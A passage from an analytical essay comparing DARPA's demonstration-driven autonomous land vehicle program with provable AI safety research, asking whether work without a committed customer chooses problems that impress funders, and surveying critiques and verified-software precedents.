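- **Access.** DARPA had intended the vehicle to serve as a national test bed for vision researchers, but the company needed it for rehearsals. In the two months before one demonstration, its engineers ran more than 400 tests. The company's computers also used a different operating system from the researchers' machines and had no connection to the ARPANET.

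Chuck Thorpe, who worked on the road-following problem at Carnegie Mellon University, feared that the program's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos." His colleague Takeo Kanade, reviewing the vehicle for DARPA in 1987, praised Martin Marietta's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven." He thought the company spent much of its time looking for existing techniques to assemble for the next demonstration.

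These complaints deserve some caution, although the details of the schedule, the late contracts and the unusable test bed do not depend on anyone's sympathies. Carnegie Mellon wanted money for a vehicle of its own, so its researchers had an interest in finding fault with the existing one. Roland also admits that he and Shiman developed "a painful empathy for the computer researchers we were studying." DARPA had commissioned their history and then withdrawn the funding.

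### The vehicle at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon got its vehicle, which is the nearest thing to a comparison. In May 1985 the university proposed to turn commercial vans into mobile laboratories, with the first two costing less than $1.2 million. Kelly resisted because he doubted there was money for more than one test vehicle. Officials in the Information Processing Techniques Office supported the idea. They reasoned that Martin Marietta's machine drew attention from Congress and the press, while researchers with a less visible vehicle could try risky ideas and fail without bad publicity.

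Budget cuts reduced the order to a single van, which the university named Navlab. It had a top speed of 20 miles per hour but first moved at 10 centimeters per second. By 1995 the university had five Navlab vehicles, one of which had reached 62 miles per hour on a highway. Navlab was still a working research vehicle when Roland and Shiman published their book in 2002.

Work on Navlab also helped improve the competing vehicle, which Martin Marietta built. In 1986 Carnegie Mellon supplied Martin Marietta with software for planning a path and detecting obstacles. In the summer of 1987 a team from Hughes, another contractor, used the improved vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route from map data and its sensors. By then the vehicle had begun to use work from researchers who had more freedom than its builders.

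Yet the comparison does not isolate the effect of the schedule, because Navlab had many more years to improve. Its developers also concluded, as late as 1991, that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, so Martin Marietta's collection of narrow programs partly reflected the difficulty of the problem. Freedom from public demonstrations also did not solve the problem of combining software from different groups. Carnegie Mellon found it easier to write its own, and most of the other SCVision research was never incorporated into a larger system.

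### What the land vehicle cost and what it gained

In November 1987 the land vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour at its formal demonstration, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic trash cans. A review panel that included Kanade met the next day. On its advice DARPA quietly dropped the milestones and turned the vehicle into a test bed, but few researchers wanted to use it. The first phase had cost more than $13 million. DARPA canceled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

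The Army did little to save it. It had no requirement for robotic combat vehicles, and one officer complained that the machine was huge, slow and painted white, and would make an easy target. But Leighty and Lane do describe a partnership in which DARPA developed navigation technology and the Army's tank command combined it with other technology and demonstrated its value to users. This kept the research at some distance from its users, and suggests that DARPA and the Army knew both needed attention.

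Roland and Shiman conclude that the land vehicle stifled the technology it was meant to advance, and used money that DARPA might have spent better on the underlying research. In hindsight, they find Kahn's view of the program more realistic than Cooper's. Planning software advanced enough to be useful, but computer vision did not, and no schedule could change that. One of the most successful applications was DART, a logistics program that DARPA added after Strategic Computing had begun. Its admirers say its contribution to the 1991 Gulf War justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on artificial intelligence.

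Cooper's approach still had benefits. The promise of military systems persuaded Congress to fund Kahn's research at all. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, planners set many technical benchmarks, such as recognizing 500 spoken words in a noisy environment, with the three systems in mind. Roland and Shiman report that the speech and language programs met or exceeded the goals of the 1983 plan. A demanding application may therefore be a useful target when the technology is nearly ready and a harmful one earlier.

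### The customers of the other two systems

If working closely with a customer distorts research, the land vehicle research should have been distorted the least, because its customer was the least involved. The table compares the three systems, using the accounts of Roland and Shiman and the Good Science Project.

| System | The service's involvement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Land vehicle | The Army had no requirement for it and gave it little support | Canceled in 1988 |
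| Pilot's associate | An Air Force laboratory did most of the direct planning, and the contractors agreed to pay half the development costs | Worked in simulation but never reached service |
| Battle management at Pacific Fleet headquarters | The Navy set the requirements, and its officers tested each version with live data | Became the most successful of the original applications |

The Navy's system benefited from a close customer. DARPA set up a test bed near the fleet's operational headquarters in Pearl Harbor, fed it the same data the headquarters received, and used the officers' comments to improve it. The Navy, unlike the Army, could tell the developers what it needed. This is strong evidence against the view that customers always make research worse, although the fleet also wanted planning software, which was closer to feasible than machine vision. A customer that asks for what is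 nearly possible will seem to help adoption, but someone worried about narrow research would see such requests as the problem.

The Pilot's Associate shows that an eager customer cannot guarantee success. In a March 1988 demonstration, the software took 180 minutes to do what a pilot would need done in 30. The developers expected faster computers to close the gap, and the Air Force was pleased enough to plan to install the software in aircraft within three years, but it was never installed.

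The land vehicle's troubles came mostly from people who were not going to use it. Kelly issued news releases and invited reporters to watch it drive because a success would help keep Congress and the services interested in Strategic Computing. The demonstrations were aimed at those who controlled the budget, so they support the claim that a public schedule designed to reassure funders can distort research, but not the broader claim that customers do.

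### Copying DARPA where there is no defense buyer

Governments have tried to reproduce DARPA's success in fields with no armed service waiting for the results. Cheney and Van Atta list American agencies for intelligence, homeland security and energy, and ImPACT, a Japanese program partly inspired by DARPA. The energy agency, ARPA-E, is the clearest test. It belongs to the Department of Energy, but utilities and private companies buy most energy technology. ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, also has no armed service to buy what it supports.

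Much of what people admire about DARPA does not require a buyer. The literature on its management, which Cheney and Van Atta summarize, emphasizes its flat organization, short-term managers and outside contractors. A government could copy all of these features for energy or medicine. The case for ARPA-E and ARIA rests on the belief that these are the features that matter.

The same literature is less helpful about how such an agency should choose problems. According to this literature, DARPA selects projects for their potential to create a new capability or meet a defense need, and its managers work with the defense community as well as with researchers. An agency without a defense community needs another way to learn which problems matter. Cheney and Van Atta also warn that they did not choose their case studies at random, and that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures. Anyone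 who models an agency on DARPA's famous programs may therefore copy the wrong things.

The Good Science Project gives customers a larger role. It names DARPA's relationships with them and the independence of its program managers as possibly the two biggest differences between DARPA and larger science funders such as the National Institutes of Health. It maintains that "all ARPA-like orgs serve some customer", whether the military, medical patients or a group of academics. With customers defined this broadly, the claim is easy to accept but rather weak. Patients and academics may benefit from research without having committed money or equipment to using it, so they are not transition customers. ARPA-E and ARIA can each name people who would benefit. To tell whether they choose better or worse problems without a committed buyer, we would need to look at their results, not just the fact that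 governments set them up.

### A distant customer is still a customer

DARPA always had customers but varied how closely it listened to them, which is the best reply to the case for distance. The Good Science Project reports that even in its most basic research, DARPA asks how the military services could use the result. In the 1960s its computing office interpreted usefulness broadly. Two later directors, George Heilmeier and Tony Tether, interpreted it more narrowly. Tether, who became director in 2001, made many funding decisions depend on whether a service had budgeted to continue the work. Heilmeier was known for insisting on military usefulness, yet he approved the stealth prototype, which led to one of DARPA's most radical successes. This weakens the claim that DARPA's radicalism came from keeping customers at a distance.

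The land vehicle fits this reply better than the case against customers. DARPA began the demonstrations and the research they depended on at nearly the same time, so Martin Marietta had to build with whatever it could buy. Roland and Shiman themselves conclude that the military services need to support programs of this kind. DARPA's next program for unmanned ground vehicles, in the early 1990s, also included demonstrations, but this time the Army helped run and pay for it.

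Better timing might have helped too. In 1985 Ronald Ohlander, who had managed DARPA's artificial intelligence research, drafted a plan to protect experimental work from the demonstration schedule. One contractor would combine the researchers' software into a working system and test it without public deadlines. About every two years, when the system was ready, the contractor would pass it to the company building the demonstration vehicle. DARPA's managers adopted the principle and chose contractors, but the officials who had asked for the plan left that autumn, and nobody finished it. DARPA canceled the land vehicle before anyone could learn whether a slower schedule would have made the vehicle a better guide for the research.

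## The case that safety research without a customer chooses problems that impress funders

DARPA staged its land vehicle's public drives largely to keep Congress and the armed services interested. Researchers in provable AI safety may face similar pressure to impress funders, and they usually have no customer to counter it. The charities and government agencies that pay for this research seldom run a system the results could protect, so they have to judge a proof by reading about it or watching a demonstration.

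### How funders can affect the choice of problem

A customer eventually learns whether a result works. If a manufacturer installs a verified flight controller and its drones still crash, it loses money and learns that the specification left something out. A funder decides on the next grant with much less evidence, perhaps a report and a talk, so it will tend to favor work that looks convincing. Good work often looks convincing, but so does work that is easy to explain and comes with a striking number.

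Funders' tastes can influence which problems researchers choose without anyone being dishonest. Suppose a researcher could either prove a property of a small, tidy system within a year, or spend three years on a messy one and perhaps get only a partial result. The tidy system is the safer proposal. Even if researchers ignored funders' tastes, those who happened to like tidy problems would win more grants and train more students.

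Funders can reduce the problem by hiring specialists or asking for outside reviews. How much they still lose depends on how well a demonstration's appearance indicates its value.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a funder must choose one of ten candidate demonstrations (all the numbers here are invented). A candidate's value is how much it would reveal about the target system, but the funder can see only how good the candidate looks. Value and apparent quality are both normally distributed, with correlation ρ. If ρ is 1, the best-looking candidate is always the most valuable, and if ρ is 0, apparent quality gives no information about value.

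On average, the best-looking of ten candidates looks about 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one. Its value is on average only a fraction ρ of that distance above typical:

expected value of the chosen demonstration = 1.54 × ρ

At a correlation of 0.3, the funder gets a demonstration worth 0.46 standard deviations more than average. At 0.7, it gets 1.08. Choosing at random would get zero, so even the less accurate judge does better than chance. But that judge can't easily notice the shortfall, because the winner looks equally good in both cases. At a correlation of 0.3, 70 percent of the winner's apparent advantage is not real.

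Inviting more proposals helps little. The best-looking of 1,000 candidates looks about 3.24 standard deviations better than average, but if the correlation between appearance and value is 0.3, its expected value is only 0.97 standard deviations above average. The better judge can expect a higher value than that when choosing from ten candidates.

The calculation favors the funder by treating how impressive a problem looks as fixed. If researchers learn what impresses a funder and put their effort into that, looks will be a weaker guide to value, and ρ will fall.

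### Why a customer may not choose better

A customer probably judges a demonstration more accurately than a funder does, but it judges whether the demonstration meets its own needs. Someone worried about frontier AI wants to know how well the demonstration transfers to frontier AI, which may be a different question. So we can't assume that the judge with a correlation of 0.7 is a customer and the one with 0.3 is a funder.

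Suppose a customer's judgment has a correlation of 0.9 with its own needs. Its choice from the ten candidates will serve those needs 1.39 standard deviations better than average. Suppose also that those needs have a correlation of only 0.2 with transfer to frontier AI, and that the customer's judgment is related to transfer only through its needs. Its judgment then has a correlation of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 with transfer, so the chosen demonstration is only 0.28 standard deviations better than average as evidence about frontier AI. The funder who judged by looks, which had a correlation of 0.3 with transfer, chose a demonstration 0.46 standard deviations better than average.

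With these numbers, the customer does better than that funder only if the correlation between its needs and transfer is above one-third. The correlation might be lower for a helicopter company and higher for a company that runs data centers for frontier models, at least for claims about the software and hardware around a model. The argument for a customer was simpler in HACMS, because the military wanted secure vehicles and Boeing lent the program a military vehicle. In AI safety, a badly matched customer could lead researchers further from the target than a funder would.

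### Dickson's criticism and the replies

Most published criticism of provable AI safety concerns what proofs can establish, not how researchers choose demonstrations. It is still relevant because it identifies successes that an audience could mistake for progress on a harder problem. One example is Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, lists it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* as one of the two most substantive critiques she knew of.

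Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to search exhaustively for design errors in the computer system that helped it land. Their proof covered the system's internal design, but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20 percent of a Mars mission's risk of failure to software. Someone who heard that engineers had "verified" the lander might easily think the proof covered the other risks too.

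Advocates of provable safety have proposed proofs about drones and DNA synthesis machines, whose dangers lie in the physical world. Dickson argues that success with software is weak evidence that such proofs are possible. He adds that they would be worth a lot of money, so examples should already exist if they were practical. This suggests that the field may lack customers because it cannot yet make what they would buy. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the same paper as Ammann, accepted that the rarity of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but replied that both the need for them and the technology are changing quickly. That is a good answer for software, because AI systems are getting much better at writing proofs, but a weaker one for physical systems, which someone must first model accurately.

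Dickson doubts that anyone can write such models for the most serious threats. He argues that researchers would have to simulate a human body over years to predict whether a new virus would harm people, while a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Researchers would also need detailed data about the body's starting condition.

Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is true, a proof that relies on it will hold. Engineers call a model that deliberately allows for more outcomes than can actually occur a "sound overapproximation". Such a model needs less data about starting conditions because it does not try to predict exactly what will happen. Ammann also suggests a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events as they happen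 and switches to a more cautious mode if they diverge.

Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to simulate, and adding three imaginary springs to the model was enough for the robot to beat most people. The robot shows that a simple model can support good performance, but, as Ammann notes, nobody had certified how large the model's errors could be, so the robot is not an example of the guarantee she is defending.

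What the advocates promised is also disputed. Dickson wrote that most of them believe they can guarantee failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe, commenting on Dickson's essay, called this unfair to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues), because the specification can itself allow some probability of harm. That is a good defense of the paper, whose framework includes verifiers of several strengths. It works less well for *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which described its approach as the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

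Dickson also argued that any guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees can be enough. In one design, a capable but unproven controller runs the system while a simple, cautious controller stands by. The proof only needs to show that, for about the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the cautious controller can recover. This suits an aircraft, which can usually return to level flight. It seems ill-suited to an AI system that might reveal dangerous information, because the disclosure can't be undone.

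Dickson's less prominent objections include the point that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the proof describes the machine in front of them, with no hidden defects or back doors. For a chatbot that users reach over the internet, this may be impossible without inspecting the company that runs it, and Dickson doubts that leading AI companies would agree to that. A customer would run into this problem immediately, but researchers who build their own demonstration never do, because they know which machine they built.

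### The demand for a demonstration

The other criticism Ammann singled out is a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and supports formal verification as one method among several. He declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims. He thinks requiring proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality.

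In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complained more bluntly that advocates point to well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are important. He added that different people often make the two arguments. This is the closest any of these critics comes to saying that the demonstrations are poor evidence about frontier AI. A proof about a railway signal supports the argument that guarantees are feasible, but listeners may take it as support for the argument that they are important.

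Hatfield-Dodds also called the whole agenda "vaporware", a term for products announced but never delivered, and wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project. A defender replied that this was unfair because *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was less than a year old and ARIA and others were funding projects that should serve as tests, but agreed that there were "not yet compelling demonstrations." Hatfield-Dodds's complaint doesn't fit the claim that researchers choose demonstrations to impress, because a field that was good at choosing impressive problems would have had more to show its critics.

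Omohundro's reply to Hatfield-Dodds shows how a problem can change in response to criticism. Hatfield-Dodds had said in his talk that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. Instead, a body such as a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the synthesis machine would block everything else. He also agreed with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the internals of today's large language models are unlikely to be practical, so the gatekeeper would check only what the AI system proposes to do.

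A gatekeeper with a list is much easier to verify, but much of the safety now comes from the board, and the list may be useless to researchers who work on new sequences. Hatfield-Dodds had earlier challenged advocates to write a specification for a biology laboratory that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research. A company that sells synthetic DNA would know how often its customers order something new. Boeing's engineers supplied this kind of knowledge in HACMS, but safety researchers would have to look for it.

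### Demonstrations for policymakers, and a bet about a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) offers the most direct evidence that advocates want demonstrations to persuade people. One of the 14 projects it lists, "Demo Networks", would consist of small, fully verified systems, such as a secure camera or communication network, that provide "tangible examples for stakeholders and policymakers." The networks would also be ready for use after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to make the public demand protection. The intended audience was therefore government more than funders, and customers would appear only after such an incident.

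Another project on the list is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. No lock company had asked for one. As evidence about frontier AI, it could loosely support only the claim about hardware around a model. But anyone can try to pick the lock, an advantage that a software proof lacks.

Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. A researcher who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no verified design or nobody has made at least three working copies. His opponent wins if, by the end of 2027, experts have made credible attempts to pick the lock and failed. One suggested test was an open challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

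The bet's terms are a reasonable substitute for some of what a customer does. They fix the test before anyone builds the lock, and they give a skeptic a financial reason to look for flaws. They also set practical requirements, such as at least a thousand possible keys. But they do not solve the specification problem. One commenter asked whether a strange custom-built device would count as picking, and another replied that defining "pick" is a large part of the difficulty. The bettors left disputes to an arbitrator, while a lock manufacturer would have had years of burglaries to consult.

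Some readers thought the projects were too modest for the claims around them. A commenter with experience in cryptography noted that Goldhaber and Omohundro's post discussed superhuman AI within a few years, while Omohundro's examples in the comments involved checking that voting systems and prediction markets work as designed. The commenter could not see how this offered an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that only the first stage was modest, since nobody can rely on verified social arrangements without secure hardware. The plan is coherent, but success in the first stage would be weak evidence about the later ones.

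### What safety researchers have demonstrated

Several groups have gone beyond proposals since 2023. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described software that studies a trained neural network, works out the algorithm it has learned, and writes that algorithm as a Python program. His team then used Dafny to prove that one such program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the training data. He called it a "toy example" and argued that it made it easier to defend a legal ban on AGI without quantitative safety bounds. The proof covers the Python program but not the network it came from, and nobody disputes the specification of addition. The inference from this example to AGI depends on Tegmark's conjecture that it will be possible to extract a larger share of the knowledge in more capable networks this way.

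His group has more recently studied programs that AI systems write together with proofs. In another talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the AI systems succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, 44 percent in the programming language Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, a language popular with mathematicians. A funder who remembers the Dafny figure will have a much better impression of the work than one who remembers the Lean figure. Tegmark's team was also applying the method to Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

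Gross and colleagues' *Compact Proofs* (2024) took on the hardest verification problem, proving how a neural network itself behaves, but did so for very small models on a toy problem. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), a post by the writer of a newsletter on guaranteed safe AI, calls the result "approximately a negative result" because similar proofs about leading models would take too many resources.

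The table shows who chose each problem and who might use the results. In all four cases, the researchers themselves appear to have chosen the problem.

| Demonstration | Who chose the problem | Who would use the result | Who funded it | Which claim about frontier AI it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified program extracted from a network that adds numbers | Tegmark's team | No evident user | Not established | The workflow, since the proof covers the extracted program |
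| AI-written programs with proofs | Tegmark's team | Programmers | Not established | The workflow |
| Verified version of Signal | Tegmark's team | Signal's users, if its developers adopt it | Not established | The workflow |
| *Compact Proofs* | Gross and colleagues | No evident user | Not established | Proof about the model's own behavior, on very small models |

Three of the four demonstrations support the claim about the workflow. The only one that addressed a model's own behavior led at least one sympathetic reader to give up on the approach.

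This last case is awkward for the argument that researchers without customers choose problems that flatter their methods. *Compact Proofs* had no evident customer, and its toy models look like the kind of tidy problem that should worry us. Yet it was informative because it measured how much computation its proofs required, and the results were discouraging. A small demonstration can reveal a good deal about a large target if it shows how the difficulty grows with scale.

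### The missing evidence about funders

There is no direct evidence that a funder's tastes influenced any of the four choices in the table. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds do not claim that one did. They argue that advocates promise too much, which could be true even if funders had no influence. Better evidence would be a harder project that a funder rejected in favor of a more presentable one, or a researcher's account of changing a proposal to suit a reviewer.

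Researchers also have other reasons to choose small, tidy problems. Most methods work on easy cases before hard ones. Goldhaber and Omohundro also expected that within two years an AI tool might produce in an afternoon a verified system that would take a team a year to build in 2024, so they recommended preparing for those tools instead of starting large efforts to build systems immediately. Someone who expects this will choose small demonstrations regardless of who funds the work.

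The clearest sign of pressure to look impressive is the language advocates use. In the discussion of Ammann's reply, one supporter described the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and admitted that this made "guaranteed safe" a misnomer. The newsletter writer likewise complains that position papers have "caused problems" by presenting proof as more than a layer. A name with "guaranteed" in it will attract more attention than one that describes a layer of protection. This shows that advocates have oversold the method, but it isn't evidence about how anyone chose a demonstration.

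Some researchers are now looking for users. The newsletter writer wants formal methods researchers to take requests from people who work on AI security. One of them, who studies how to contain AI systems that may be untrustworthy, asked the writer to make sure that SSH, the standard software for logging in to remote computers, "isn't broken." A field-wide agenda, *AI Security Priorities* (2026), ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, and includes the infrastructure on which companies train and run AI models. These needs are much closer to frontier AI than a helicopter company's would be. Neither the request nor the ranking yet commits money or a system to using the result.

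## The case that provable AI safety can do without a defense-style customer

Advocates of provable AI safety respond to the charge that they lack a customer by arguing that a demonstration can show that a way of working is possible, even if it does not resemble the system people worry about. They also expect frontier models to write proofs about other software, so that nobody would have to prove anything about the models themselves. Both claims could hold even if no company or ministry has promised to use the results, but each depends on conditions that a demonstration may not test.

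### What a small demonstration can show

Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples of problems their framework might solve, from tasks that are nearly practical to a system that would find ways to stabilize the climate. The first is translating a program from C, where memory errors are easy to make, into a safer language such as Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to be free of certain kinds of security flaw. The world model only has to cover which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation. As of 2024, researchers had solved only simple cases, and it can be hard to define what counts as doing the same thing when the two programs have different structures.

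A translator of this kind isn't a miniature frontier model, but Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial successes are useful even if their most ambitious proposals fail. They also argue that a company relying on testing has to pay for it again with every new AI system, whereas a good specification and a working proof tool could serve later systems at much lower cost. On this view, a demonstration is valuable partly because it produces tools that can be reused.

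Tegmark and Omohundro recommend a similar order of work. They would postpone requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and begin with problems people can already state precisely, such as securing logins, blockchains, private messages and critical infrastructure. They call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. The argument over what counts as picking a lock suggests that they are optimistic, but specifying this requirement is easier than specifying good behavior in a chatbot.

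This argument holds if the demonstration and the target are difficult for the same reason. If verification is rare mainly because proofs take experts years to write, then automating a small proof is good evidence that larger ones can be automated. The evidence is much weaker if the main obstacle is deciding what to prove or persuading anyone to use the result. The argument also requires that the tools work on problems other than the one they were developed for.

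Verified systems eventually need users too, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect governments to make sure they have them. They compare their plan with drug regulation, in which a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine, and so has a reason to invest heavily in clinical trials. Under their plan, legislation would create customers after the research had shown what was possible, whereas defense programs try to find the user before the research ends.

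Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a check that needs no buyer. Regulators and other outsiders can dispute the assumptions in a specification and a world model because those assumptions are explicit. Hatfield-Dodds did this informally when he challenged advocates to specify a safe biology laboratory. But outside critics choose what to examine and have no duty to continue, while a manufacturer that installs a flight controller has to deal with its faults.

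### Models as the authors of proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code does. They would have humans write the specification, with AI assistance, and leave the other three steps to AI systems. They summarize the division in one rule: "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

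They also expect, though they admit this is controversial, that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network is very good at learning because a computer can improve it through many small adjustments. Once it has learned an algorithm, they argue, ordinary software can run that algorithm just as efficiently. AI systems would therefore do the learning, and people would deploy verified programs that contain what the networks had learned.

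This version of the plan requires someone to get the knowledge out of the network. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI system may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. They hope other AI systems could extract the knowledge by studying the network from outside. Tegmark's program for adding numbers shows this on a tiny scale, but developers still deploy today's frontier models as networks.

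Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a less demanding version, in which the network can stay in use and remain opaque if a verifier checks each output before it has any effect. This requires only that the verifier be sound (it never accepts a false proof) and that the theorem mean what people think it means.

Models have become far better at writing proofs since the two papers appeared. The cost of proofs used to be a serious obstacle. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), the proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler. Galois, the company that designed HACMS's programming languages, tried the coding agent Claude Code when it was new. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many complex steps independently but still needed an expert as "project manager".

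In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean ran the checker the next day and expressed "full confidence" in the result. People who expected models to take over writing proofs were right, and small demonstrations of that workflow in 2023 and 2024 were better evidence of this than their modest subjects suggested.

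People still need to interpret a passing check. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. That works for invalid proofs, but a model can also give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which include some Lean code. The post says that readers need to test AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done so systematically for these papers. It also mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug. Hindustan Times explains that the checker's core has versions in several programming languages, so people can run a proof through more than one, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear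 in another.

### Companies that verify their own products

A company that proves its own products correct doesn't need a separate customer. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, among the organizations that already use formal methods. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, is now a vice president there (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*).

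AWS engineers began using formal methods in 2011 to check the designs of their storage and database services. They wrote each design in a precise notation called TLA+ and had a computer search it for sequences of events that would break a rule. In one database design, they found a fault that appeared only after 35 steps, which testing was very unlikely to find. The company later built a tool that turns customers' access rules into logical formulas and answers questions such as whether a store of files is open to the public. For Cedar, its language for writing such rules, AWS proved properties of a mathematical model and then tested the working code against the model with many random inputs.

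In each case AWS chose the problem because its own services would fail or leak data if it got the answer wrong, and its engineers used the results. They were willing to leave some things unproved. The proof about Cedar covers a model, and they test the code against that model. A researcher who wanted an impressive result might have preferred a complete proof about a smaller program.

The work at AWS is good evidence that a program can choose useful problems without a military service or an aircraft company. It doesn't show that researchers can do so without users, because AWS has users in-house. The problems AWS works on are at least close to some that matter for frontier AI. The secure data centers that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would also have to isolate their tenants from one another, and a cloud company already has commercial reasons to want that.

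### Browser makers and Airbus

Verified cryptography is a better precedent for researchers who start without a buyer. Browsers use cryptographic routines to set up secure connections, and a small arithmetic error in these routines can expose secret keys. Academic groups, some working with Microsoft, developed verified versions. Mozilla added one to Firefox in 2017, and Google soon adopted verified arithmetic from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Chrome.

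The researchers chose the problem, but published standards had already fixed what each routine must compute, so the specification didn't depend on a customer's engineers. The browser makers still had a demanding requirement that new code not slow down connections. They could replace one routine without changing the software around it. They adopted a few small pieces of verified code, and the browser as a whole remained unverified.

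Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends a similar target. It proposes verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, "with concrete plans for adoption of the verified code." Planning for adoption partly replaces a customer, because researchers have to ask early who maintains the program and whether the maintainers would accept a replacement.

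Airbus is a less helpful example for those who want to do without customers. French researchers built Astrée, a tool that can prove a program free of faults such as division by zero, and adapted it to the style of Airbus's flight-control software. Airbus used it on software for the A340 and A380. Airbus had to give aviation regulators evidence about its software anyway, so a tool that supplied the evidence was worth paying for. The researchers picked the mathematical technique, but Airbus's code determined what the tool had to handle, much as Boeing's helicopter did in HACMS.

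Airbus engineers evaluated CompCert on flight-control code, a smaller step than using it to compile software for aircraft in service. MTU, a German engine maker, used the compiler for software that controls emergency generators in nuclear power plants. CompCert's developers had chosen their problem years earlier without such a buyer. It helped that a compiler must preserve the meaning of the programs it translates, a requirement they could state without consulting users.

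### A rule that pairs researchers

A funder can also require researchers to work with someone who knows the problem. The U.S. National Science Foundation did this in a program that its *Formal Methods in the Field* describes. Each proposal needed at least one lead investigator from formal methods and one from the "field", meaning another area of computer science that would benefit. Applicants had to explain how the two would keep working together, and both had to attend an annual meeting. Awards could reach $1 million over up to four years.

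The two investigators chose the problem, but NSF would not fund theory without a strong connection to an application, work that ignored realistic problems in the field, or projects that merely applied existing methods. The last rule keeps research from becoming routine engineering, but it could also exclude useful work, such as proving an important piece of security software correct with established tools, however many people depended on the software.

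The rule brings in expertise but doesn't require the commitment that would make an organization a customer. Field investigators had to work for universities or nonprofit research organizations, so a company's engineers could not serve as investigators. NSF also prohibited voluntary cost sharing, so a company could not show its interest by pledging money in the proposal. A separate track for moving tools into practice asked applicants to identify an early adopter and encouraged work with industry. NSF expected to make about seven of these awards, worth up to $150,000 each, or about a tenth of the program's $10.5 million budget. Naming an adopter is easier than getting one to commit, and so is listing routes to impact, as ARIA has done for Safeguarded AI.

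The solicitation explains what NSF wanted to fund, but is not evidence that pairing led to better choices or to adoption. A comparison with grants from the same period that did not require pairing would help. For AI safety, the obvious version would pair a verification researcher with someone who runs the computers that companies use to train frontier models. Many of those people work for the companies, so NSF's rules would have kept them from serving as investigators.

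### Frontier laboratories as suppliers and users

The frontier laboratories are the customers who would matter most for claims about frontier AI, and in 2026 several of them began producing proofs about software. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal verification company. Jason Gross, a co-author, also led *Compact Proofs*, an earlier study that tried to prove how a small network behaves, whereas the 2026 work used Claude to write proofs about software.

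The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. Rocq, a separate program, checked the proofs, which ran to 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

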